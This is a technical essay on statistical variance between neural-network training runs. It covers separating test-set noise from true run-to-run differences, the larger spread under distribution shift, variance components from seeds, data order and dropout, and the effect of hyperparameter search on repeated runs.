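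After 64 passes, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a spread of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and a few runs scored above 95%, which is about a tenth fewer errors than average. To test whether those runs were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. The run with the highest score on the first half did not beat the average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

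Errors on different images were almost independent. A run that failed on one image was about as likely as other runs to fail on another. For example, 36.2% of runs got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

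Fully independent errors would have produced a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed standard deviation was 0.149. Subtracting the variances gives a true standard deviation between runs of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.033 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. Noise therefore accounted for about 95% of the observed variance.

After only four passes, by contrast, the observed spread was 0.56 points and the true spread was 0.52, so a run that scored higher really was better. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the analysis with a much faster training procedure and 10,000 runs of each of several settings. In every setting, the true variance was at most a fifth of the test-set variance.

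Longer training doesn't always make runs equally good. Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, with 1,725 test pairs. Test-set noise was about 0.8 points for both models, as expected with the same test set, but BERT-Large had nearly 100 times as much true variance as BERT-Base.

| Training procedure and test set | Observed spread | True spread | Share of variance that is real |
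|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet, validation set | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-Base, MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large, MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Choosing the run with the best validation score out of many would help with BERT-Large, but barely with BERT-Base. The BERT-Base runs in the top 15% on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

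### The argument for training once

These results support an argument that one run per training procedure is enough. If all runs have nearly the same true accuracy, any one of them represents the procedure. A developer who trains on CIFAR-10 for 64 passes gets a model whose true accuracy is typically within 0.03 points of the procedure's average. The standard error from measuring that model's accuracy on 10,000 images is about 0.23 points, seven times as large. A second run would add little, and the developer would do better to collect more test images.

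I find no flaw in this for a stable procedure and in-distribution accuracy, but it is easy to stretch too far. 

The argument concerns true accuracies, which nobody observes directly. If a developer trains one model with each of two equally good procedures and compares the models on the CIFAR-10 test images, noise alone gives the difference in accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, so a gap of 0.3 points would be unremarkable.

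Training procedures also differ in how stable they are, and the observed spread can understate the difference. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the observed spread on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose fivefold. Real differences between runs are clearer for BERT-Large, the four-pass runs, and the text-labeling models of Reimers and Gurevych, where one run often really was better than another run of the same method.

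### Five test sets, 1,000 runs

Distribution shift is the more important exception. Jordan trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on ImageNet 1,000 times and scored every run on five test sets:

| Test set | Contents | True spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Photographs from the same source as the training data | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs meant to match the original ones | 0.071 |
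| ObjectNet | Familiar objects in unusual settings and positions | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 |

Every row uses the same runs and the same weights, so stability depends on the test set as well as the training procedure. The true variance on sketches was 57 times as large as on the validation set. Jordan estimates that a set of 50 runs will, on average, include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point.

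The two smallest figures are imprecise, even with 1,000 runs. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images as the validation set, so its scores are noisier, and a rough calculation puts its true spread anywhere from zero to about 0.1 points. The apparent doubling from 0.034 on the validation set to 0.071 on ImageNet-V2 could therefore be chance. The spreads on the three shifted sets are clearly larger.

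A run that did well on one test set was rarely much better on another. Nine of the ten pairs of sets had an R² below 0.01, so scores on one set accounted for less than 1% of the variance on the other. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with an R² of 0.14, probably because both contain many sketch-like images. Test-set noise makes all these correlations look weaker than they are. On the validation set, only about 8% of the variance comes from real differences between runs, so its R² with any other set could hardly exceed 0.08. Still, a developer could not have used validation accuracy to find the run that was best on sketches.

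Under shift, the single-run argument therefore fails at its first step, because one run no longer represents the training procedure. The same happens in Camelyon17 on a larger scale. If its test set of about 85,000 image patches were sampled independently, noise at 70% accuracy would produce a spread of at most 0.16 points, but the observed spread at the new hospital is 6.4 points. However, those patches come from only ten slides, so the runs might differ by more or less on other slides from the same hospital. The decomposition assumes that test examples are independent, so when they come in groups, the tester should treat the slide or the patient as the unit.

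The split-half check gives a similar answer for certified robustness, where ten runs ranged over 83 points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% between test sets in its own experiments, compared with 3.1% in Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment. At least some of those seeds really were better than others, though the paper does not generalize from two figures that differ so much.

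### Why shift exposes differences

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers a partial explanation based on logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a tumor classifier uses two features, cell shape and color tint, and the tint is 0 in every training image. Training changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so the tint weight stays at its random starting value. This doesn't affect scores at the training hospitals, where the weight is always multiplied by 0. But at a new hospital where the tint is 3, each run adds three times its own random tint weight to the score.

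Their theorem shows more generally that if the training inputs lack some direction of variation, the training data fully determine the model's behavior on inputs like those in training, while the starting weights determine its behavior on other inputs. Jordan considers the ImageNet results evidence that the same happens in neural networks, since sketches lie further outside the training data than ImageNet-V2 does.

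The theorem covers fewer cases than the evidence. Logistic regression has a single best solution on the training inputs, but neural networks have many, and their runs can differ even when they start from the same weights. Jordan still calls the cause of the extra variance unknown.

### A stress test with 400 examples

Suppose a stress test has 400 examples, each with two possible answers. Several runs of one training procedure average 20% error on it, with a spread of 3 points. How much of that spread reflects real differences between the runs rather than test-set noise?

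If only the total scores are available, there is a shortcut. Jordan showed that for two-way classification the noise variance is approximately

error rate / (2n).

Here the noise variance is 0.20/800 = 0.00025, which gives a standard deviation of 0.016, or about 1.6 points. In squared points, the observed variance is 9 and the noise variance is 2.5, which leaves 6.5 for real differences between runs. Most of the variation is therefore real, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points.

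The shortcut assumes class-wise calibration, which Jiang and colleagues described in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021). Under this assumption, if 30% of runs label each image in some group "tumor", then 30% of the images in that group show tumors. Let q be the share of runs that answer "tumor" for each image in a group. A run can be wrong by answering "tumor" for a healthy image, with probability q(1 − q), or "healthy" for a tumor, with probability (1 − q)q, so the error rate is 2q(1 − q). The per-example variance is q(1 − q) whichever answer is right, which is half the error rate.

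The formula is very accurate in-distribution. Jordan turned CIFAR-10 into 511 two-way tasks by grouping its classes in different ways, and the formula predicted the spread of test scores with an R² of 0.996. With more than two classes, it gives only a lower limit, which is the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of classes.

Distribution shift can break the assumption that the networks are calibrated as an ensemble. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was markedly worse on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but includes images from ImageNet. They also point out that checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

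HANS shows that the shortcut formula can badly overestimate noise. On one type of passive sentence, nearly every BERT run gave the same wrong answer. With 99% error and 400 examples, the formula would predict 3.5 points of noise, but the noise cannot exceed 0.5 points because the runs hardly disagree. A tester who relied on the formula could dismiss a real difference as noise.

The per-example estimator avoids this problem. Suppose ten runs all get the same 280 of the 400 examples right and the same 40 wrong, and half the runs get each of the other 80 wrong. The average error is still 20%. Each of those 80 examples has a variance of 0.25 × 10/9 = 0.278, and the rest have none. The average variance over all 400 is 0.056, and dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a noise spread of 1.2 points instead of 1.6. The estimate of the true spread rises from 2.6 to 2.8 points.

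When a paper reports only total scores, a tester can still bound the true spread between runs without assuming calibration. The noise variance is at most p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average error rate. In this example, the noise is at most 2.0 points, so the estimate of the true spread must lie between 2.2 and 3.0 points. Having only a few runs adds further uncertainty.

### When to buy examples and when to buy runs

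A tester with a limited budget can label more test examples or pay for more training runs. For the average accuracy of a procedure, the squared standard error is approximately

T/K + D/(Kn) + H/n,

where K is the number of runs, n the number of examples, T the true between-run variance, D the average per-example variance, and H the variance in difficulty between examples. Reveron-Fonseca uses a formula of this kind to plan tests of game-playing agents.

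More runs reduce the first two terms but not the third, because a test set that happens to be hard is hard for every run. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, make the same point about the common practice of retraining on a fixed split of the data and averaging the scores, and they recommend splitting the data again for each run. New splits of the training data would not enlarge a stress test from a new hospital, because the stress test is separate from that data, so only new test examples reduce the third term.

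For the 400-example stress test, the shortcut's figures give these standard errors, in points:

| Runs | 400 examples | 1,600 examples | 6,400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With a single run, adding four more runs nearly halves the error, while using sixteen times as many examples barely reduces it. With five runs, quadrupling the runs or the examples helps about equally. With 20 runs, the main limit is having only 400 examples. The tester can also reuse labels for every later model after paying for them once, an advantage the table doesn't show.

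Anyone measuring the spread itself should first make sure the test set is large enough to keep the noise small. Here the noise variance equals the true variance at about 150 examples and falls to a tenth of it at about 1,500. Beyond that, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of runs.

In two recent experiments, enlarging the test sample did little or nothing to reduce the differences between training runs. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test of accent fairness from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and measured the ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's. The interval that reflects the choice of recordings became nine times narrower, but the spread across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studied an image generator with 25 training seeds. Retraining the generator changed its quality score 3.2 times as much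 as drawing a new set of images from the same model, and generating more images could not reduce the differences between seeds.

Whether the variance between runs comes mostly from real differences or from evaluation noise can depend on the measure, even for the same runs. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent 30 times each to find a ball in a small maze, then replayed every trained agent three more times. The randomness of a single evaluation accounted for 16% of the variance between runs in final success for one kind of agent and 37% for the other. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task, it accounted for 76%. Replaying the same trained agents changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs, because many runs were close to the threshold. More evaluations make such a verdict much more reliable, but improve the success rate estimate only slightly.

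The 64 test mazes varied so much in difficulty that no number of training runs would have been enough to estimate one agent's average success on unseen mazes to within 5 points. Similarly, a developer who has tested a tumor classifier at one new hospital can use more patches and more runs to establish how the procedure performs there, but a claim about new hospitals in general requires testing at more hospitals.

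## Splitting the spread among seeds, data order and other sources

Real differences between runs can come from the starting weights, the data order, dropout or other random choices. A variance component is the part of the total variance that comes from one such source. A tester who knows the components can decide which parts of training to repeat. For example, if most of the variance arises during pretraining, even fifty fine-tuning runs of a single pretrained model will miss most of the variation in the full training procedure.

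### Main effects, interactions and two kinds of design

A source has a main effect if changing it changes the average score, taken over all values of the other sources. Two sources interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In this invented example, a developer trains a classifier from two sets of starting weights, each with two data orders:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
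|---|---|---|
| Starting weights A | 80% | 60% |
| Starting weights B | 60% | 80% |

Each set of weights averages 70%, and so does each data order, so neither source has a main effect. The scores still differ by 20 points, and all of that variation comes from the interaction between weights and data order.

This is a crossed design, because every set of weights is paired with every data order. In a nested design, each value of one source has its own separate values of the other. For example, a developer might pretrain five models and fine-tune each one three times, with fresh random choices for every run. Nested designs suit expensive pretraining, but they cannot reveal an interaction, because no two pretrained models share a fine-tuning run's random choices. Any interaction is counted in the fine-tuning component.

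### The estimators on a small table

Say a developer trains three classifiers and tests all of them at the same three hospitals, using two fresh batches of images for each classifier at each hospital. The crossed random-effects model treats every score as a sum:

y_smr = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr.

Here μ is the overall mean, a_s is the effect of run s, b_m is the effect of test environment m (a hospital), (ab)_sm is their interaction, and e_smr is the noise in repeat r. The effects are "random" because we treat these runs and hospitals as samples from larger populations. The variance components are the variances of a, b, (ab) and e. The scores below are invented.

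| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 65, 67 | 66, 68 | 73, 75 | 69 |
| Run 2 | 67, 69 | 74, 76 | 81, 83 | 75 |
| Run 3 | 75, 77 | 82, 84 | 83, 85 | 81 |
| Average | 70 | 75 | 80 | 75 |

The calculation starts with the noise and works up:

1. Repeat noise. The two scores in each cell are 2 points apart, which gives a variance of 2.
2. Interaction. If run and hospital effects simply added up, run 1 would average 69 + 70 − 75 = 64 at hospital A. It averages 66, which leaves 2 points unexplained. Six of the nine cells have a leftover of 2 or −2 and the rest have none, so the squares add up to 24. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives 6. An average of two scores still contains half the noise variance, so the interaction variance is 6 − 1 = 5.
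3. Runs. The run averages of 69, 75 and 81 have a variance of 36. An average over three hospitals still contains a third of the leftover variance of 6, so the run variance is 36 − 2 = 34.
4. Hospitals. The hospital averages have a variance of 25, and the same correction leaves 23.

These figures are very rough because they come from only three runs. If the run averages are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation is about 3 to 38 points.

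With only one batch per cell, the first step would be impossible. The leftovers would mix interaction and noise, with a combined variance of about 7, and we couldn't tell from the table how much came from each. We could still calculate the run and hospital estimates, because they require only the combined figure.

### Thirty paired seeds in a maze

Reveron-Fonseca fitted this model to the maze-playing agents, with mazes in place of hospitals and replays in place of image batches. The agents were either LSTMs, which carry information from one step to the next, or MLPs, which have no memory. Both kinds trained on the same 30 seeds. Repeating six of the training runs reproduced their weights exactly, so the repeat noise comes from evaluation alone.

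These are the components for the MLP. The middle columns describe the outcome of a single episode, and the last two describe the score of a run that plays each of the 64 mazes once.

| Source | Variance of one episode | Share | Variance between run scores | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.0032 | 1% | 0.0032 | 58% |
| Maze | 0.0911 | 37% | 0 | 0% |
| Run × maze | 0.0184 | 8% | 0.0003 | 5% |
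| Repeat noise | 0.1313 | 54% | 0.0021 | 37% |

The run's percentage share of the variance is hard to interpret without knowing which variance is meant. The run accounts for about 1% of the variance in single-episode outcomes but 58% of the variance in averages over 64 episodes. A single episode either succeeds or fails, and the result depends mostly on luck and the maze. Averaging over 64 episodes reduces the noise and the interaction between run and maze, and maze difficulty drops out because every run faces the same mazes.

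The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the MLP in 58.9%. The LSTM did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. From the components of the paired difference, Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between the two agents. Detecting a 20-point gap takes 3 seeds, a 10-point gap 11, and a 5-point gap 43. Replaying each agent three times lowers the last figure only to 36. If each run is judged only on whether the agent learned the task, detecting a 10-point gap in the share of successful runs takes 93 seeds, or 46 with three replays.

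Using the same seeds for both agents seems not to have made the comparison more precise. The success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP, so if the runs were unrelated, the difference between an LSTM run and an MLP run would have a standard deviation of 12.0. The published interval for the gap implies about 12.2. Each seed fixed the order of the training mazes for both agents, but the seeds that gave one agent a high success rate apparently didn't tend to do the same for the other. Sharing seeds across methods only helps if a seed has a similar effect on each method.

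Measuring a gap precisely does not show what causes it. In a second experiment, on new mazes, the LSTM reached 95.0%. A memory-free MLP of the same size reached 65.1%, or 91.7% when it also received the number of steps elapsed. The LSTM's advantage over the MLP was real, but it came mostly from tracking elapsed time, which matters because episodes end after 32 steps and later successes earn less.

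### Fine-tuning runs inside pretraining runs

Yang and Park (2026) ran a nested experiment under shift in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the distances, angles and other relations between 5,175 cities, without giving the cities' coordinates. The models differed only in their starting weights and data order. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. The cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the stress test mixed the two regions.

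The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the stress test ranged from 7% to 50%. To find out which stage was responsible, Yang and Park took seven of the pretrained models and fine-tuned each one 14 times. The F statistic compares the variance between pretrained models with the variance among fine-tuning runs of the same model, and would be about 1 if pretraining made no difference. It was 125. With 14 runs per model, the pretraining component's share of the variance is

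(F − 1) / (F − 1 + 14) = 124/138 = 90%.

This probably overstates the share for a typical set of models. The seven models came from every level of performance, including the top level, which only 3 of the 278 models reached. Seven models chosen at random would usually have performed more similarly.

Even so, the example shows what a nested design can save. With P pretrained models and k fine-tuning runs of each, the squared standard error of the procedure's mean is

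V_pre/P + V_fine/(Pk),

where V_pre and V_fine are the two components. If they make up 90% and 10% of the variance, fine-tuning one model 14 times only reduces the squared error from 100 to 91 (in units of 1% of the variance). Pretraining a second model and fine-tuning each once reduces it to 50.

### The seed against a design choice

Ginjala and colleagues crossed the seed with how strongly the model compresses audio, to see which affects fairness more. They adapted Granite-Speech-2B, in which a component between the speech encoder and the language model compresses the audio into tokens. Their five compression settings gave between 63 and 168 tokens per ten seconds of speech. Fewer tokens give the language model less detailed information about what the speaker said.

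They trained all five settings with one seed and the standard setting with six. They also trained three settings with three seeds each in a 3×3 grid. These sets overlap, so there were 14 runs, each making one pass through 460 hours of recorded speech. Across the six seeds at the standard setting, word error rates spanned 0.04 points in-distribution and 8.57 on Common Voice. With a language model four times as large, word error rates across three seeds spanned 0.06 points in-distribution and 2.66 on Common Voice.

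The main fairness measure was the normalized gap, which is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall error rate. On Fair-Speech, a test set with demographic labels, Black speakers had the highest error rate at every compression setting. Their error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the usual 95% interval, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

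Ginjala and colleagues divided the variation in each measure across the 3×3 grid into a part associated with the compression setting, a part associated with the seed, and a remainder.

| Measure | Compression | Seed | Remainder | Seed share with three more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 8.3% | 85.3% | 6.4% | 83.6% |
| Ethnicity, worst-to-best ratio | 40.6% | 53.2% | 6.2% | 68.9% |
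| Accent, normalized gap | 1.1% | 91.0% | 7.9% | 91.6% |
| Gender, normalized gap | 87.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 52.5% |
| Age, normalized gap | 90.8% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 17.8% |

The seed accounts for the largest share of the spread for ethnicity and accent, and compression does for gender and age. These shares depend on the measure: the seed's share for ethnicity falls from 85.3% to 53.2% when a ratio replaces the normalized gap. Shares from nine runs can also change a lot when more runs are added. The last column adds three more seeds at the standard setting, which raises the seed's share for gender from 9.4% to 52.5%.

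Some variation will line up with the seed by chance. If neither the seed nor compression had any effect, each would still account for 25% of the variation in a 3×3 grid on average, and the remainder would account for 50%. The seed's 85.3% is well above that, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. Ginjala and colleagues decided in advance to use the ethnicity gap as their main measure only if the seed's standard deviation was at least 1.5 times that of compression, which favors a large seed share. They also report a p-value of 0.009 from shuffling the seed labels within each compression setting. Three seeds in three settings allow only 36 distinct arrangements, including the observed one, so the p-value cannot be below 1/36, or about 0.028.

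The remainder could have two causes. A seed's effect might depend on the compression setting, which would be an interaction, or a second run of the same cell might give a different result, because the researchers did not switch off GPU nondeterminism. The grid has one run per cell, and only repeated runs within cells could separate the two causes.

The large seed share shows that a seed's effect on the ethnicity gap largely carried over from one compression setting to another, unlike in the maze experiment. This is plausibly because all 14 runs started from the same pretrained weights and a given seed produced the same data order at each setting.

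### Dropout, more data and a seed budget

Because all runs started from the same weights, the seed could affect only data order and dropout. Ginjala and colleagues repeated the training with four seeds and dropout switched off. The standard deviation of the ethnicity gap fell to 78% of its earlier value, and those of three other measures fell to between 92% and 96%. They conclude that dropout is not the main source. However, the variance of the ethnicity gap fell to 61% of its earlier value, so dropout might account for as much as 39% of it, though four seeds are too few to tell. The rest probably comes from data order, plus any effect of GPU rounding, which was not controlled.

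Some of the variation in fairness reflects variation in accuracy. The accent ratio varied most across seeds, but it rose and fell with the overall error rate (a correlation of 0.94). After adjusting for the error rate, only 4% of the variance in the accent ratio remained, compared with 81% for the ethnicity gap.

The seed had less effect relative to compression at 960 hours of training data than at 460. Its standard deviation exceeded that of compression for 23 of 30 combinations of test and measure at 460 hours, but for only 6 at 960 hours, where the recordings were also more varied. From 100 to 460 hours, however, the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap grew by a factor of 1.37. Training for three passes instead of one also increased that effect, by a factor of 1.2.

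The study uses these spreads to calculate how many seeds per system are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 or 1.0 between two systems. It also calculates the smallest difference between two single runs that exceeds ordinary seed variation. The table gives both results.

| Measure | Spread across six seeds | Seeds to detect 0.5 | Seeds to detect 1.0 | Threshold for single runs |
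|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 0.108 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 5 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 94 | 24 | 3.38 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |

The thresholds are 2.77 times the spread because the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, and 1.96 × √2 = 2.77.

One seed is enough in the first row only because a difference of 0.5 is nearly five times the spread of the normalized gap. For a difference of 0.1, the same calculation gives 19 seeds per system. The requirements also depend on the square of a spread estimated from six runs. If scores are normally distributed, the requirement of 5 seeds for the ethnicity ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 30. Ginjala and colleagues describe the entries as accurate only to an order of magnitude. At 960 hours, the requirement for the ethnicity ratio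 drops to 1, so a seed count chosen for one training set may not suit another.

### Shares that add up to 320%

Shares of the variance from a balanced grid add up to 100% by construction. Many researchers instead vary one source at a time and compare the resulting spread with the spread when everything varies. The single-source variances usually add up to more than the full variance, though they would equal it if the sources contributed separately.

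| Experiment | Spread, all sources | Spread, one source at a time | Shares of the full variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, accuracy | 0.26 | Weights 0.23, order 0.25, augmentation 0.23, GPU rounding 0.22 | 78 + 92 + 78 + 72 = 320% |
| Language model, loss | 0.0082 | Weights 0.0076, order 0.0072 | 86 + 77 = 163% |
| Image generator, quality score | 0.438 | Training noise 0.336, weights 0.294, order 0.221 | 59 + 45 + 25 = 129% |

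The first row comes from Summers and Dinneen, who did 100 runs per condition. For the second, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 300-million-weight language model five times per condition in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The third comes from *The FID Lottery*, where "training noise" means the random noise that the generator's training method adds at every step.

The second row deserves little weight because a standard deviation from five runs can easily be 40% too high or almost two-thirds too low. The results are also compatible with the two sources contributing equally and separately, in which case each alone would produce a spread of 0.0058.

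The evidence for the first row is much stronger, and Jordan replicated it with 4,000 runs per condition. After 64 passes through CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights gave a spread of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when starting weights, data order and augmentation all varied. But after a single pass, varying any one source alone gave 25% to 40% less variance than varying all three.

Long training amplifies small differences until their source hardly matters. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight, the accuracy of the changed and original runs differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both runs eventually reached about 90% accuracy, but as different models. Introducing the random variation only after 50 of the 500 passes produced almost as much final spread as introducing it at the start, so the divergence does not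 depend on the first few passes. A network with a single layer did not diverge like this.

Jordan repeated the test by multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

These experiments show that one source of randomness can change which images a model gets wrong, but they hardly test whether it can produce the full range of better and worse models. Most of the variance in Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs is test-set noise, and any source that makes runs disagree about images as often as new seeds do will produce about as much of that noise. Even if starting weights contributed nothing to the true spread of about 0.033 points, varying them alone would only reduce the observed spread from 0.160 to roughly 0.157 points.

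*The FID Lottery* provides a counterexample. Its score, FID, compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. In a control experiment, 24 runs differed only in GPU rounding. Their final weights differed by 5% to 6% of the weights' overall size, but their scores had a spread of 0.047, a ninth of the spread when everything varied.

### What a share can mean

Interactions explain how shares can exceed 100%. With two sources, starting weights A and data order B, the full variance is

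V = V_A + V_B + V_AB,

where V_A and V_B are the main effects and V_AB is the interaction. A researcher who varies only the starting weights, and averages the result over many fixed data orders, measures V_A + V_AB. Varying only the data order gives V_B + V_AB. The interaction counts twice, so the two shares add up to 100% plus the interaction's share. Taken at face value, Kim and colleagues' figures would mean an interaction of 63%, with main effects of 23% for starting weights and 14% for data order.

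A source's "share of the variance" can therefore mean either the variance produced when it alone varies, V_A + V_AB, or the variance removed by fixing it while the rest vary, only V_A. In the invented table of two sets of weights and two data orders, varying either source alone produces 100% of the variance, yet fixing either one removes none of it. Summers and Dinneen's results are close to this extreme.

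Fixing a source by accident has the same consequences. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, a 2026 paper on models that process images and text, the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the data order, so all three runs in each group saw the examples in the same sequence. The paper presents the resulting standard deviations as a lower bound on the full spread. That holds on average over data orders, but the spread for the one order used could be larger than the full spread.

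Two large crossed grids of training runs measured such interactions directly. *The FID Lottery* combined each of 10 sets of starting weights with each of 15 pairings of data order and training noise. Some sets did somewhat better on average, but even the best set came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and many ranked in the top three under one pairing and the bottom three under another. A developer who finds good starting weights therefore can't count on them doing well with a new data order.

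Yang and Park found even less carryover on their stress test, where a good model depended on the particular combination of starting weights and data order. They took the starting weights and data orders of ten pretraining runs and trained once with each of the 100 possible combinations. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02).

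### Data order or starting weights?

Researchers disagree about whether starting weights or data order matters more, and Jordan lists several conflicting results. Fort and colleagues (2019) found that starting weights had the larger effect on disagreement between runs when the learning rate was below its best value. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the starting weights reduced disagreement while fixing the data order did not. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found a larger effect from data order. For measures of group fairness, Ginjala and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ganesh and colleagues in which data order dominated.

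Studies may disagree partly because they measure a source's share of the variance in two ways. If most of the variance comes from interactions, varying only the data order produces a large spread, while fixing only the data order barely reduces it. Training length and learning rate also affect the result, since short runs leave less time for small differences to grow. Studies also measure different outcomes, and average accuracy, a fairness gap and disagreement between predictions need not respond to the same source. Some procedures leave few sources to compare. In Ginjala and colleagues' adaptation runs, for example, no trainable weight started at random.

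Newer results do not consistently show whether starting weights or data order matters more. Starting weights had the larger effect in *The FID Lottery* and, by a negligible margin, in Kim and colleagues' experiment. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used versions of the PolyPythias models that vary only the starting weights or only the data order. The kinds of text that contributed most at each stage of training were much the same in every version, though data order may have caused slightly more variation.

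*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) provides the most relevant comparison for distribution shift, crossing five model seeds with three data orders. Neither source affected in-distribution accuracy, and the two had similar effects on accuracy under shift. Changing one source alone most often changed accuracy under shift by at least 10 points, and the largest differences exceeded 90 points. A tester who wants the full spread should therefore change both the seed and the data order in every run, and doesn't need to know which matters more.

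## Hyperparameter tuning and repeats that are not independent

A tester who changes both the seed and the data order in every run usually still keeps the same hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Developers normally search for good hyperparameters by training a model with each of many combinations and keeping the combination with the best validation score. The result depends partly on chance, since another search would try other combinations or use other seeds, and might end with a different winner. Ten runs at one tuned setting are therefore independent draws of training at that setting, but not of the whole procedure of searching and then training, because they all share the result of a single search.

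### One search, ten runs

Suppose, using invented numbers, a developer's search for a tumor classifier ends at setting A half the time and at setting B the other half. At a new hospital, models trained with A average 76% and models trained with B average 72%. Single runs with either setting have a spread of 4 points. The whole procedure averages 74%, but a developer whose search found A could train a thousand models with it and still conclude the whole procedure averages 76%.

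Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared two ways of estimating the whole procedure's average from k repeats. The ideal way is to run a new search for every repeat and train one model with the best settings found. If a search takes T trials, this requires roughly k × T runs. The other way is to search once and train k models with the best settings found, which requires k + T runs.

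Let V be the variance of one score when everything is redrawn, including the search, and let ρ be the average correlation between two repeats that share a search. Retuning for every repeat gives an average with variance V/k. Tuning once gives

V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV and stays there. The k repeats are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ.

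In the example, the two settings lie 2 points either side of the average, so the search contributes a variance of 4. Variation between runs at the same setting contributes 16. V is therefore 20 and ρ is 4/20, or 0.2. Ten repeats at one setting give about as much information as 3.6 independent repeats, and adding more repeats at that setting can never give more information than five independent ones.

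| Repeats | Effective number, tuned once | Standard error, tuned once | Standard error, retuned every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The arithmetic is the same as for fine-tuning a single pretrained model many times. The developer would report a standard error of 4/√10, or 1.3 points, when the true figure is 2.4. The developer couldn't detect this from the ten scores, which show only the 4-point spread at one setting. Estimating ρ takes at least two searches.

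A second hyperparameter search helps a lot. Five runs at each of two independently tuned settings are equivalent to 5.6 independent repeats, more than any number of runs at one setting can provide. With 200 trials per search, this design takes 410 runs, compared with 210 for a single search and 2,010 for ten.

Tuning once can also bias the average downward. If a search picks a setting because it happened to suit one seed or data split, later runs at that setting will tend to do worse. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) warns of this risk in its own results, because its searches trained each setting only once, as repeating every trial would have taken too much compute.

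### Five tasks, 200 seeds

Bouthillier and colleagues measured these effects on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in larger ones, judging the sentiment of film reviews, natural language inference, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 models, changing only that source's seed. For tuning, they ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of three search methods, keeping the training seeds fixed.

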